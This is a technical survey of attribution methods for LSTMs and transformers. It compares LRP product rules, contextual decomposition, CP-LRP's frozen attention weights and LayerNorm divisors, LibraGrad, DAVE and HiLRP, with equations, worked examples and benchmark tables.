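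| Rule | Forget gate | Old memory | Input gate | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Equal split | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Proportional | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Absolute-proportional | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The last two rows compare the activations themselves, as Arras and colleagues do in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. These rows are identical because all four activations are positive, but they would differ if the candidate were negative.

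### How relevance fades along the sequence

Under signal-take-all, the old memory receives the full relevance of its product:

$$R(c_{t-1}) = \frac{f_t\, c_{t-1}}{c_t}\, R(c_t)$$

Repeating this from the last step $T$ back to step $k$ gives the relevance of the candidate at step $k$:

$$R(g_k) = \left(f_T\, f_{T-1} \cdots f_{k+1}\right) i_k\, g_k\, \frac{R(c_T)}{c_T}$$

Arras and colleagues derive this for a simplified cell in which the candidate depends only on the current input. They point out that the product of forget gates tends to shrink exponentially, so only recent steps receive much relevance unless the gates stay close to 1. For the first word of a twenty-word sentence, the product is $0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$ if every forget gate is 0.9, but only about two millionths if every gate is 0.5.

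This fading matches the network's behavior, because $(f_T \cdots f_{k+1})\, i_k\, g_k$ is exactly what step $k$ contributed to the final memory. A word's relevance therefore falls only as fast as the forget gates shrink that contribution.

The equal-split rule adds a second source of fading. It halves the memory's share at every forget gate and once more at the input gate:

$$R(g_k) = \frac{1}{2^{\,T-k+1}} \left(f_T\, f_{T-1} \cdots f_{k+1}\right) i_k\, g_k\, \frac{R(c_T)}{c_T}$$

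Repeated halving multiplies the relevance of the first of twenty words by an extra factor of $1/2^{20}$, or about one millionth, even if every forget gate equals 1 and the memory keeps that word perfectly. The other half of each split goes to the forget gate and from there partly to later words, so a filler word near the end of a review can receive relevance just because the network left its memory unchanged at that point.

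### The gap in the Taylor argument

The Taylor argument for signal-take-all, which expands the product around the nearest point where it is zero, is only approximate when the signal passes through a tanh. Arras and colleagues model the relevance of a gated product as

$$\hat R(u_g, u_s) = \sigma(u_g)\,\tanh(u_s)\, C$$

where $u_g$ and $u_s$ are the pre-activations of the gate and the signal, and $C$ is a constant. At the nearest zero, $(u_g, 0)$, the slope of tanh is 1, so the signal's term in the expansion is

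$$R_s = \sigma(u_g)\, u_s\, C$$

The amount to distribute, however, contains $\tanh(u_s)$ instead of $u_s$. These are nearly equal for small values but differ more as tanh flattens out near 1 or −1. In the example above, a candidate of 0.8 has a pre-activation of about 1.10, so the expansion assigns it 0.55 although the product is only 0.40. With a pre-activation of 3, the expansion assigns about three times too much.

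Signal-take-all ignores this excess and gives the signal exactly the relevance of the product. The Taylor expansion therefore justifies giving the gate no relevance, but the amount the signal receives comes from conservation. Arras and colleagues note that the excess disappears if tanh is replaced with ReLU or removed.

### Tests on arithmetic and film reviews

The addition and subtraction networks from the first section provide a direct test of the rules. Each has one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. At every step, the network receives a pair of numbers. The two numbers that matter, $n_a$ and $n_b$, appear in one slot of the pair and the distracting numbers appear in the other, with zeros elsewhere. The networks were trained on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested on sequences of 13 or 14.

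The table shows Arras and colleagues' averages over the 50 networks for each task. If the scores were correct, both correlations would be 1 on addition, they would be 1 and −1 on subtraction, and the two positions that matter would have 100% of the relevance. Contextual decomposition, a method designed for LSTMs, is explained below.

| Method | Addition: $n_a$ | Addition: $n_b$ | Addition: share on both | Subtraction: $n_a$ | Subtraction: $n_b$ | Subtraction: share on both |
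|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient × Input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
| Equal split | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| Absolute-proportional | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |
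| Proportional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |

Only signal-take-all and Gradient × Input pass both tasks. Spreading relevance evenly over the sequence would put about 15% on the two important positions, and the proportional rules barely improve on that. The equal-split results seem to come from repeated halving. The first number is further from the end than the second, and its distance varies more between sequences, so equal numbers can receive very different scores. This fits the correlations on addition, which are 0.29 for the first number and 0.51 for the second.

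Gradient × Input does well here, although its attributions for a simple product sum to twice the product's value. A likely reason is that a sigmoid close to 0 or 1 has a slope near zero, so a fully open or closed gate passes back almost no gradient and behaves like a constant. Addition also requires no gating, since the network can ignore the order of the numbers. Subtraction is harder because the network must track which number came first.

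To test on real text, Arras and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy on full sentences was only 46.3%. They removed up to three words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. In correctly classified sentences, they removed the words with the highest relevance for the true class first, which should reduce accuracy. In misclassified sentences, they removed the words with the lowest relevance for the true class first, which should increase it.

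In the next table, 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of following the occlusion scores for the class probability.

| Method | Correctly classified, highest first | Misclassified, lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, raw class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
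| Absolute-proportional | −1 | −1 |
| Equal split | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion has an advantage because it computes its scores in nearly the same way as the test. Signal-take-all almost matches it on correctly classified sentences and needs only one backward pass. On misclassified sentences, signal-take-all achieves half as much as occlusion with probabilities, but the same as occlusion with raw class scores. The equal-split rule performs no better than chance on these LSTMs, despite the Shapley argument in its favour. Arras and colleagues found much the same ranking when they removed up to five words.

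Signal-take-all can assign relevance to words such as "not", which work by modifying other words. Arras and colleagues averaged the rule's scores over 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that the network classed as negative. The negation averaged 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. In 347 phrases like "very good" that the network classed as very positive, the intensifier averaged 1.1 and the positive word 4.5. Since the rule can give a word relevance only through the candidates, this network apparently writes at least part of a negation into memory as a signal.

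### Finding the subject of a verb

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested attribution methods using subject-verb agreement. They trained an LSTM to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence is singular or plural. For example, after "the link provided by the editor above", the verb should be singular because the subject is "link". When the network predicted correctly, an attribution method scored a hit if it gave the subject the highest relevance.

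| Method | Hits on the subject |
|---|---|
| LRP with gates held constant | 86% |
| Occlusion | 86% |
| Cell decomposition | 86% |
| DeepLIFT with gates held constant | 85% |
| Integrated Gradients | 78% |
| Gradient × Input | 73% |
| Always the last word | 66% |
| Random word | 27% |

DeepLIFT is related to LRP and explains how the output differs from the output for a baseline input. Cell decomposition is an older method for LSTMs that follows each word's addition to the memory through the later forget gates. Poerner and colleagues tested no other product rule, so their results support signal-take-all over the gradient methods but don't show whether it beats an equal split. They also acknowledge that the subject is not always the only clue to the verb's number. In "few if any events in history", "few" already indicates a plural verb.

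They assumed that the network uses the subject and, on that basis, evaluated the attribution method. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, instead relied on signal-take-all LRP to evaluate the network. Hao studied a larger language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units and started the backward pass from the difference between the scores for the two verb forms, such as "are" and "is".

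On simple sentences like "The senators laugh", the network always preferred the correct verb form, but LRP gave the subject the largest score in only 65% of cases. Across ten sentence templates, this figure ranged from 16% to 65%. The network also tended to predict more accurately on templates where LRP found the subject more often (correlation 0.65). Hao takes this as evidence that the network matches verbs with their subjects.

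The word "the" often scored as high as the noun, even though it is the same for singular and plural nouns. These scores alone can't show whether the network used "the" or whether LRP scored it too high.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed contextual decomposition (CD) to score whole phrases as well as single words. It works during the forward pass. For a chosen phrase, CD splits the output and the memory at every step into two parts:

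$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

The $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts contain everything that involves other words. The calculation has five steps:

1. Write each gate and candidate as a sum of contributions from the current word, the two parts of the previous output, and the bias.
2. Multiply out the products, so that each becomes a sum of cross-terms.
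3. Assign a cross-term to the phrase if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. Assign all other terms to the remainder, including those that multiply two biases.
4. Split $\tanh(c_t)$ in the same way as the gates and multiply both parts by the whole output gate. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting this gate too did not improve the results.
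5. After the last word, multiply $\beta_T$ by the output weights to get the phrase's score for each class.

Sigmoid and tanh are not additive, so step 1 needs a rule for dividing their values. CD divides them in the manner of Shapley values, by averaging over orders. For a tanh with two terms, the contribution of $y_1$ is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

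The earlier memory update shows how the split works. Let the chosen phrase be only the current word. Suppose that the input gate of 0.5 consists of 0.2 from this word, 0.1 from earlier words and 0.2 from the bias, and that the candidate of 0.8 consists of 0.6 from this word and 0.2 from earlier words. The product of 0.4 then splits into

$$\underbrace{(0.2 + 0.2)\cdot 0.6}_{\text{phrase: } 0.24} \;+\; \underbrace{0.1 \cdot 0.6 + 0.5 \cdot 0.2}_{\text{remainder: } 0.16}$$

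The old memory adds 0.9 to the remainder, so the new memory of 1.3 consists of 0.24 from the phrase and 1.06 from everything else.

The phrase can lose credit later even if the memory keeps its information. Suppose the next forget gate is also 0.9, with 0.3 coming from the next word and 0.6 from the phrase and the bias. The phrase keeps $0.6 \cdot 0.24 = 0.144$, and $0.3 \cdot 0.24 = 0.072$ moves to the remainder because the next word helped keep the gate open.

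Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. In "used to be my favorite", CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. They also compared word scores with the weights of a logistic regression, a linear model that ignores word order. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for CD, 0.72 for IG, 0.51 for occlusion and 0.38 for Gradient × Input. On Yelp reviews, the correlation was slightly higher for cell decomposition (0.56) than for CD (0.52).

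Arras and colleagues object that a model that ignores word order is not a suitable reference for an LSTM. The LSTM may treat "favorite" as a sign of a negative review when it follows "used to be". A positive score would then describe the word's usual meaning rather than its effect in this sentence.

CD's failure on subtraction is more serious because the correct scores are known. Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make the division in step 1 inaccurate. Step 3 may also contribute, because the sign of a number in subtraction depends on whether the other number came before it, and CD assigns such interactions to the remainder. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on CD, also lists the allocation of credit between a phrase and its interactions as a source of error, separate from the error of splitting the nonlinear functions.

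Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, generalized CD by letting the user choose which cross-terms belong to the phrase. Their main version borrows from signal-take-all. The phrase gets a cross-term if it supplies the signal and other words supply the gate, but not if it supplies the gate and other words supply the signal. In the example, this moves 0.06 from the remainder to the phrase, bringing the phrase's total to 0.30, which is the whole gate times the word's part of the candidate. They argue that a verb's form depends on its subject, but the words in between determine when the network should use that information, which original CD would discard.

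They applied this method to subject–verb agreement in sentences with a second noun between the subject and the verb. The table shows how often the network chose the correct verb form using all its information, only the subject's contribution, or only the contribution of the biases inside the LSTM.

| Sentence type | Full network | Subject only | Biases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, singular noun between | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
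| Singular subject, plural noun between | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |

The biases favour singular verbs, so the network predicts a singular verb unless a plural subject provides evidence against it. The plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common in the training text, so this default does not simply reflect frequency. Hao used a language model with the same source and architecture, and a default stored in the biases may partly explain why the subject often failed to get the highest score.

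The size of the effect depends on when the bias is added. Murdoch and colleagues always add it first when averaging over orders, which gives it more credit. Jumelet and colleagues average over all orders. When they excluded all interactions with biases, accuracy on simple singular sentences was 7.7% with the bias first and 69.7% with all orders. Their overall conclusion was the same either way, but the convention for dividing credit can greatly change how important a component appears.

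### LSTMs redesigned for attribution

Signal-take-all's scores on the arithmetic tasks became less accurate when Arras and colleagues gave the LSTMs more memory cells. They suspect that these networks also store the values of the numbers in their gates, which the rule ignores. They note that the same can happen on addition if all the numbers are positive.

One solution is to change the network so that its gates never read the input directly. Arras and colleagues propose the following cell, where $a_g$ and $a_h$ are fixed scaling factors:

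$$
\begin{aligned}
g_t &= a_g\, \sigma(U_g x_t + b_g) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The cell has no forget gate, so early inputs do not fade. Its candidate is always positive, so contributions to the memory cannot cancel out and leave the epsilon rule dividing by a number close to zero. New input enters only through the candidate, and the gates receive only the cell's previous outputs. Because the memory can never decrease, the candidate and the input gate have negative biases to keep it from drifting upwards when nothing important happens.

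A simpler version also removes the output gate, so that a later input can't hide an earlier contribution by closing the gate or reveal one by opening it. The simplest version has no gates and updates its memory by $c_t = c_{t-1} + g_t$, so it needs no product rule. It can still solve some sequential tasks if different cells learn to respond at different times.

These changes limit what a cell can do. Its memory only grows, so it cannot erase anything, and Arras and colleagues expect that some tasks will require more cells. They leave open how much the redesigned networks can represent. The approach also doesn't help explain an existing LSTM, because the new cell requires training another network.

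### An event that acts only through a gate

Arras and colleagues used an LSTM without forget or output gates to compare product rules on a small game. An agent moves left or right along a line, where it can pick up a moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent already has the moneybag, and the reward comes at the end. The LSTM learned to predict this reward from the record of moves and pickups.

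The game contains a true product. If $m$ is 1 when the agent has picked up the moneybag and 0 otherwise, and it then picks up three coins, the reward is

$$m \cdot (1 + 1 + 1) = 3$$

Without the moneybag, the reward would be zero. The trained network stored the moneybag in its memory and used this information to open the input gate for counting coins. Because the moneybag affected the prediction through a gate, signal-take-all assigned all the relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag.

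The equal-split and proportional rules did assign relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. In the idealized formula, an equal split would give 1.5 to the moneybag and 0.5 to each coin. In the actual network, a little relevance remained in the input gate of the first step, because that step has no earlier output to pass it to. When the agent collected coins without the moneybag, the coins correctly received no relevance. Arras and colleagues illustrate these results with individual episodes, which show that signal-take-all can miss a necessary event but not how often it does.

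The equal-split rule works here because the memory passes from step to step without a forget gate, so its relevance is not halved each time, as it is in standard LSTMs. The Taylor argument for signal-take-all doesn't apply, since the gate and the candidate are both sigmoids and their product is never zero. Which rule is better thus depends on the cell's design and on what the trained network uses its gates for.

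RUDDER, a method for training agents, is also designed to trace a late reward back to the events that caused it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) train an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward and then divide this total among the agent's actions. They considered LRP and IG for the division but preferred a simpler method, in which the LSTM predicts the total at every step and each step is credited with the change in the prediction. In the coin game, picking up the moneybag would immediately raise the predicted reward and so receive credit without any product rule.

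Arjona-Medina and colleagues rejected LRP and IG because both use information from later in the episode. The same action in the same situation could then receive different rewards depending on what happened afterwards, which makes learning noisier. Their experiments on artificial tasks and 52 Atari games all used changes in the prediction instead, so RUDDER's results are not evidence for LRP. An agent's learning success would also be a weak test of attribution. They proved that redistributing the reward leaves the best strategies unchanged, even if inaccurate scores slow the agent down.

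## Attention output with the attention weights held constant

The input can change an attention head's output through the values, the keys, and the query at the attending position. Gradient × Input includes all three effects, and its attributions usually don't sum to the output.

Ali and colleagues worked out the size of the difference. They leave out the value matrix, which can count as a separate linear layer, so the output at position $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} x_j$. They also let the queries come from a second sequence $x'$, which in most language models is the same as $x$. Their Proposition 3.1 is

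$$\sum_j R(x_j) + \sum_i R(x'_i) = \sum_i R(o_i) + 2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(z_i, x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}$$

Here $z_i$ stands for the matching scores at position $i$, and $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ is a covariance in which each token counts in proportion to its attention weight:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_i(z_i, x) = \sum_j a_{ij} z_{ij} x_j - \Big(\sum_j a_{ij} z_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_j a_{ij} x_j\Big)$$

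It is positive when the tokens with the highest scores also have the largest values.

The factor of 2 arises because the keys and the query each add one covariance. Raising a single score $z_{ij}$ changes the output at the rate $a_{ij}(x_j - o_i)$, since any attention that token $j$ gains comes from the other tokens. Each score is proportional to its key, so the keys' Gradient × Input attributions sum to $\sum_j a_{ij} z_{ij}(x_j - o_i)$, which equals the covariance. Each score is also proportional to the query, so the query's attribution is the same sum.

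Ali and colleagues state the proposition for centred inputs, meaning the attention-weighted averages of the scores and of the tokens are both zero. Taken literally, this would make every output zero, because the output is the weighted average of the tokens. The equation doesn't need this assumption, because both extra terms in the general version in their appendix are already covariances.

### A head with two tokens

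Suppose the tokens are the single numbers 2 and 0, the query is fixed, and each score is the token times $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 \approx 0.55$. The scores are then $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and 0, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is $0.75 \cdot 2 + 0.25 \cdot 0 = 1.5$. The slope with respect to the first token has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_1} = \underbrace{0.75}_{\text{through the value}} + \underbrace{0.75 \cdot 0.55 \cdot (2 - 1.5)}_{\text{through the key}} \approx 0.96$$

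Multiplying by 2 gives the first token about 1.91. The second token gets nothing because it is zero, so the total exceeds the output by 0.41. The covariance is the same:

$$0.75 \cdot 1.10 \cdot 2 - (0.75 \cdot 1.10)\cdot 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

If the query also depended on the input, it would receive another 0.41 and the total would be 2.32.

Gradient × Input can also assign too little. If the head multiplies each token by −0.55 instead, the attention weights become 0.25 and 0.75 and the output falls to 0.5, but Gradient × Input assigns only 0.09. The method therefore gives some heads too much credit and others too little, and no single correction factor would fix both.

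The error is zero if both scores are equal, and it becomes small again if one token receives nearly all the attention. For example, with a score of 5 for the first token, the output is 1.99 and the excess is only 0.07.

### Why LayerNorm loses relevance

LayerNorm causes a more severe error. Its divisor includes a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

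Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues gives the relevance that remains after Gradient × Input passes through this layer:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 is left. Without $\epsilon$, the layer would be homogeneous of degree zero, so by Euler's theorem the scores would sum to exactly zero.

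Four activations of 3, 3, 1 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the normalized activations are 1, 1, −1 and −1 if $\epsilon$ is negligible. In this example, the output to explain is the first normalized activation.

| Method | First 3 | Second 3 | First 1 | Second 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divisor held constant | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

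The individual scores can be nonzero even when their total is zero. In language models, however, LayerNorm usually normalizes each word's vector separately, and a word's score is the sum over its vector. That score then includes only relevance that arrives by another route, such as a residual connection around the layer.

Edin and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of a model's components. The vector that enters LayerNorm is a sum of the outputs of earlier attention heads and MLPs. If one output grows, the divisor grows too and shrinks all the others. If an experimenter removes one, the layer amplifies the rest. The gradient includes this compensation, so it underestimates a component's direct contribution.

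### Holding both factors constant

Ali and colleagues repair both layers by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants during the backward pass. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Each layer then becomes linear, and the usual LRP rule for linear layers applies. For attention this gives

$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_m a_{im}\,x_m}\,R(o_i)$$

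and for LayerNorm

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N}\right)}{\sum_m x_m\left(\delta_{mj} - \frac{1}{N}\right)}\,R(y_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of activations in the mean and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The divisor itself does not appear because it cancels. In the two-token head, the first token now receives $0.75 \cdot 2 = 1.5$, which is the whole output.

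Nobody needs to program these rules separately. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, `detach()` keeps a number's value but stops gradients from passing through it:

```python
# attention head
A = torch.softmax(Q @ K.transpose(-2, -1) / d**0.5, dim=-1)
O = A.detach() @ V

# LayerNorm
centred = x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
divisor = (centred.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()
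y = centred / divisor.detach()
```

The model's predictions stay the same, and running ordinary Gradient × Input on the modified code produces the CP-LRP scores. This is also slightly faster than unmodified Gradient × Input because the backward pass has less to compute. On film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified version.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attention rule is the signal-take-all rule from LSTMs. It also notes that the early versions had no rule for the activation function inside the MLP. The identity rule handles this function, and it can also be implemented with `detach()`, by writing $g(z)$ as $z \cdot \frac{g(z)}{z}$ and holding the fraction constant.

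*MambaLIFT* gives another way to restore the total in LayerNorm, without holding the divisor constant. It compares every activation with its value for a reference input. It then splits the change in the normalized activations between the centred activations and the scaling factor, giving each half of the joint term. This accounts for the scaling factor's effect, but the scores depend on the choice of reference.

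### Tests of the two rules

Ali and colleagues first checked whether each example's scores sum to the model's output. They trained one transformer on film reviews and another on handwritten digits, then plotted the outputs against the sums. With CP-LRP, the points lay near the diagonal, and the small deviations probably came from biases. With Gradient × Input, the points were much further away, and on the digits the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

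They then tested the rankings on nine datasets (seven of text, one of molecules and one of digits). The activation test starts with an empty input, adds the most relevant parts first, and records the probability of the correct class. The pruning test removes the parts with the smallest absolute scores first and records the squared change in the output. In the table, high numbers are better for activation and low numbers are better for pruning.

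| Method | Activation, mean of nine datasets | Activation, film reviews (SST-2) | Pruning, film reviews (SST-2) | Pruning, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.535 | 0.664 | 3.97 | 9.12 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.728 | 0.847 | 2.10 | 6.69 |
| Attention rule only | 0.737 | 0.855 | 2.02 | 6.43 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.777 | 0.907 | 1.78 | 5.02 |
| Both rules | 0.783 | 0.908 | 1.56 | 4.88 |

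The two rules together had the best result on every dataset in both tests, ahead of several methods based on attention weights. Most of the improvement comes from the LayerNorm rule, which alone raises the mean activation score by 0.049. The attention rule alone raises it by 0.009 and makes pruning results worse than those of plain Gradient × Input on three of the nine datasets. These results are strong evidence for freezing LayerNorm's divisor but much weaker for freezing the attention weights. *RelP* (2025), a method for finding circuits in language models, uses the LayerNorm rule in every model it covers and no special rule for attention.

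Arras and colleagues tested CP-LRP on larger language models, with a rule for every layer. They used subject-verb agreement, as Poerner and colleagues had done for LSTMs, and built a dataset of about 29,000 examples from natural text. They attributed the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms to the input tokens. They counted a hit for a method if the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance.

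| Model | CP-LRP | Gradient × Input | Size of the gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 68.8% | 29.2% | 77.5% | 8.0% |
| BERT large | 56.0% | 21.2% | 55.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 26.2% | 59.2% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 32.1% | 57.9% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 36.5% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 37.7% | 27.5% | 24.1% |

In every model, CP-LRP found the subject at least roughly twice as often as Gradient × Input, which did no better than chance on GPT-2 small. On BERT base, the size of the gradient did better than CP-LRP even though it doesn't divide the output among the tokens, so scores don't have to add up to the output to find the subject. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results vary so much between model families.

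### Tokens that only steer attention

The attention rule gives queries and keys no relevance, even when they affect the output. In the two-token head, a query of zero would make both scores zero, so the head would attend equally to both tokens and output 1 instead of 1.5. The query therefore accounts for 0.5 of the output, but CP-LRP gives it no relevance. Gradient × Input gives it 0.41, so the excess that breaks conservation is also a rough estimate of the query's effect.

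Keys have the same problem. Deleting the second token would leave all the attention for the first and raise the output to 2. CP-LRP gives the second token a score of zero because its value is zero, even though its presence lowers the output by 0.5. (Gradient × Input misses this effect too, because it multiplies the slope by zero.)

Most tokens still receive some relevance through their own values. A token receives none only if its sole effect is on the attention weights, like the moneybag in the coin game, which affected the reward only through a gate. Attribution graphs, which trace how a language model's internal features influence one another, usually hold the attention weights constant too, so they have the same limitation.

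Holding the attention weights constant can remove information about word order from the attribution. Many language models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so positions affect the output only through the attention weights. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) treats the rotation as a fourth factor alongside the query, key and value, and gives each an equal share of the relevance.

Holding the attention weights constant also limits what CP-LRP can establish in practice. Ali and colleagues used it to look for bias in a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that classifies film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the model most strongly towards a positive label, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed it towards a negative one. These scores show what the names contributed through their values.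 If a name also changed the attention weights on other words, its score would not include that effect.

AttnLRP passes relevance to queries and keys to avoid this loss, but whether it does better than CP-LRP depends on the model and the test.

### LibraGrad and the remaining layers

LibraGrad applies the same kind of repair to every layer of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Mehri and colleagues count the biases as inputs and find that four kinds of transformer layer break conservation. Networks built from linear layers and ReLU preserve it, which helps explain why gradient methods worked well on older image classifiers.

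| Layer | Repair in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| GELU or SiLU activation | Write it as input times gate and hold the gate constant |
| Gated MLP | Give half the gradient to each branch |
| LayerNorm | Hold the divisor constant |

They also prove that the relevance scores for any quotient add up to zero if its numerator and divisor both conserve relevance. This is because the numerator's scores add up to the output and the divisor's scores add up to minus the output.

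Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad with several gradient methods on seven vision transformers. One method was FullGrad, which adds the contributions of the biases to Gradient × Input. The gap between FullGrad's total and the model's output averaged 11.0 without LibraGrad and 0.0 with it. For the version of CP-LRP they tested, the gap averaged 216, mostly because it was 1,233 on EVA2-S. That model has gated MLPs, which CP-LRP's two rules don't cover, although this may not be the only cause of the large gap.

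LibraGrad also improved the rankings. The next table shows averages over the seven models, where higher is better in both columns. The deletion test removes the most relevant patches first, and the segmentation test measures how well the scores match the outline of the object. FullGrad+ sums the FullGrad scores from every layer.

| Method | Deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4 | 38.3 |
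| Gradient × Input | 30.7 | 39.9 |
| Gradient × Input with LibraGrad | 45.1 | 54.8 |
| CP-LRP | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 43.4 |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 64.2 | 67.9 |

The best method here does not conserve relevance, because it counts contributions again at every layer. Repairing the gradients and combining many layers both helped, but the repair failed in some cases. On medical X-rays, for example, it lowered the deletion score of Gradient × Input from 25.5 to 21.6.

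To find out which repairs matter, Mehri and colleagues left them out one at a time on EVA2-S.

| Version of FullGrad+ | Deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Without the attention repair | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Without the LayerNorm repair | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Without either of these | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Without the gated MLP repair | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Without the activation repair | 71.6 | 79.3 |
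| No repairs | 48.0 | 51.5 |

As in the tests by Ali and colleagues, the LayerNorm repair has the largest effect on deletion. The attention repair, which freezes the attention weights, adds 6.5 points to the deletion score when LayerNorm is also repaired. Without the LayerNorm repair, it lowers the score from 61.2 to 49.9, so it can be worse than making neither repair, at least on this test. The segmentation scores don't show the same pattern. The activation repair makes almost no difference, and Mehri and colleagues suggest that these activations mostly operate where their gates are saturated.

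Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, arrive at the same principle by another route. They write each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by that input, plus a constant bias:

$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$$

The derivative then has two parts, the matrix $L(X)$ itself and a term for how the matrix changes with the input. DAVE drops the second part, which amounts to detaching the attention weights, the divisor and the gates of the activation functions. It then averages the result over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image.

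On DeiT III, a vision transformer, DAVE's highest score fell on the correct object in 65.8% of cases, compared with 53.8% for AttnLRP and 30.0% for Gradient × Input. These figures reflect both of DAVE's steps, so they don't show how much of the gain came from dropping the second part of the derivative.

### HiLRP and the check on totals

Many recent vision transformers merge neighbouring patches as the image passes through the network, restrict attention to small windows, or replace the softmax. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, avoid deriving new rules for each design by sorting its operations into four types:

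- Linear maps follow an LRP rule for linear layers.
- For products of two activations, HiLRP holds one factor constant.
- For normalizations and gates, it holds the divisor or the gate constant.
- Operations that only move activations around, such as cutting an image into windows, pass their relevance along unchanged.

If every step conserves relevance, so does the whole chain. A new design needs a new rule only if it contains an operation outside the four types already covered. HiLRP uses CP-LRP for attention by default because CP-LRP kept 0.82 of the relevance in the HiLRP tests, compared with 0.29 when relevance was passed through the softmax.

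HiLRP also stops with an error if any normalization layer runs without its rule. Without this check, a single such layer could reduce the total relevance to zero and the program would still produce a heatmap. A layer can be missed by accident because a popular library of vision models contains variants of LayerNorm that a change to the standard version doesn't affect.

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with AttnLRP on five networks for which AttnLRP has no complete set of rules. The table gives the sum of the scores as a fraction of the output (1 is exact) and how often the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object.

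| Network | AttnLRP: sum | AttnLRP: on object | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
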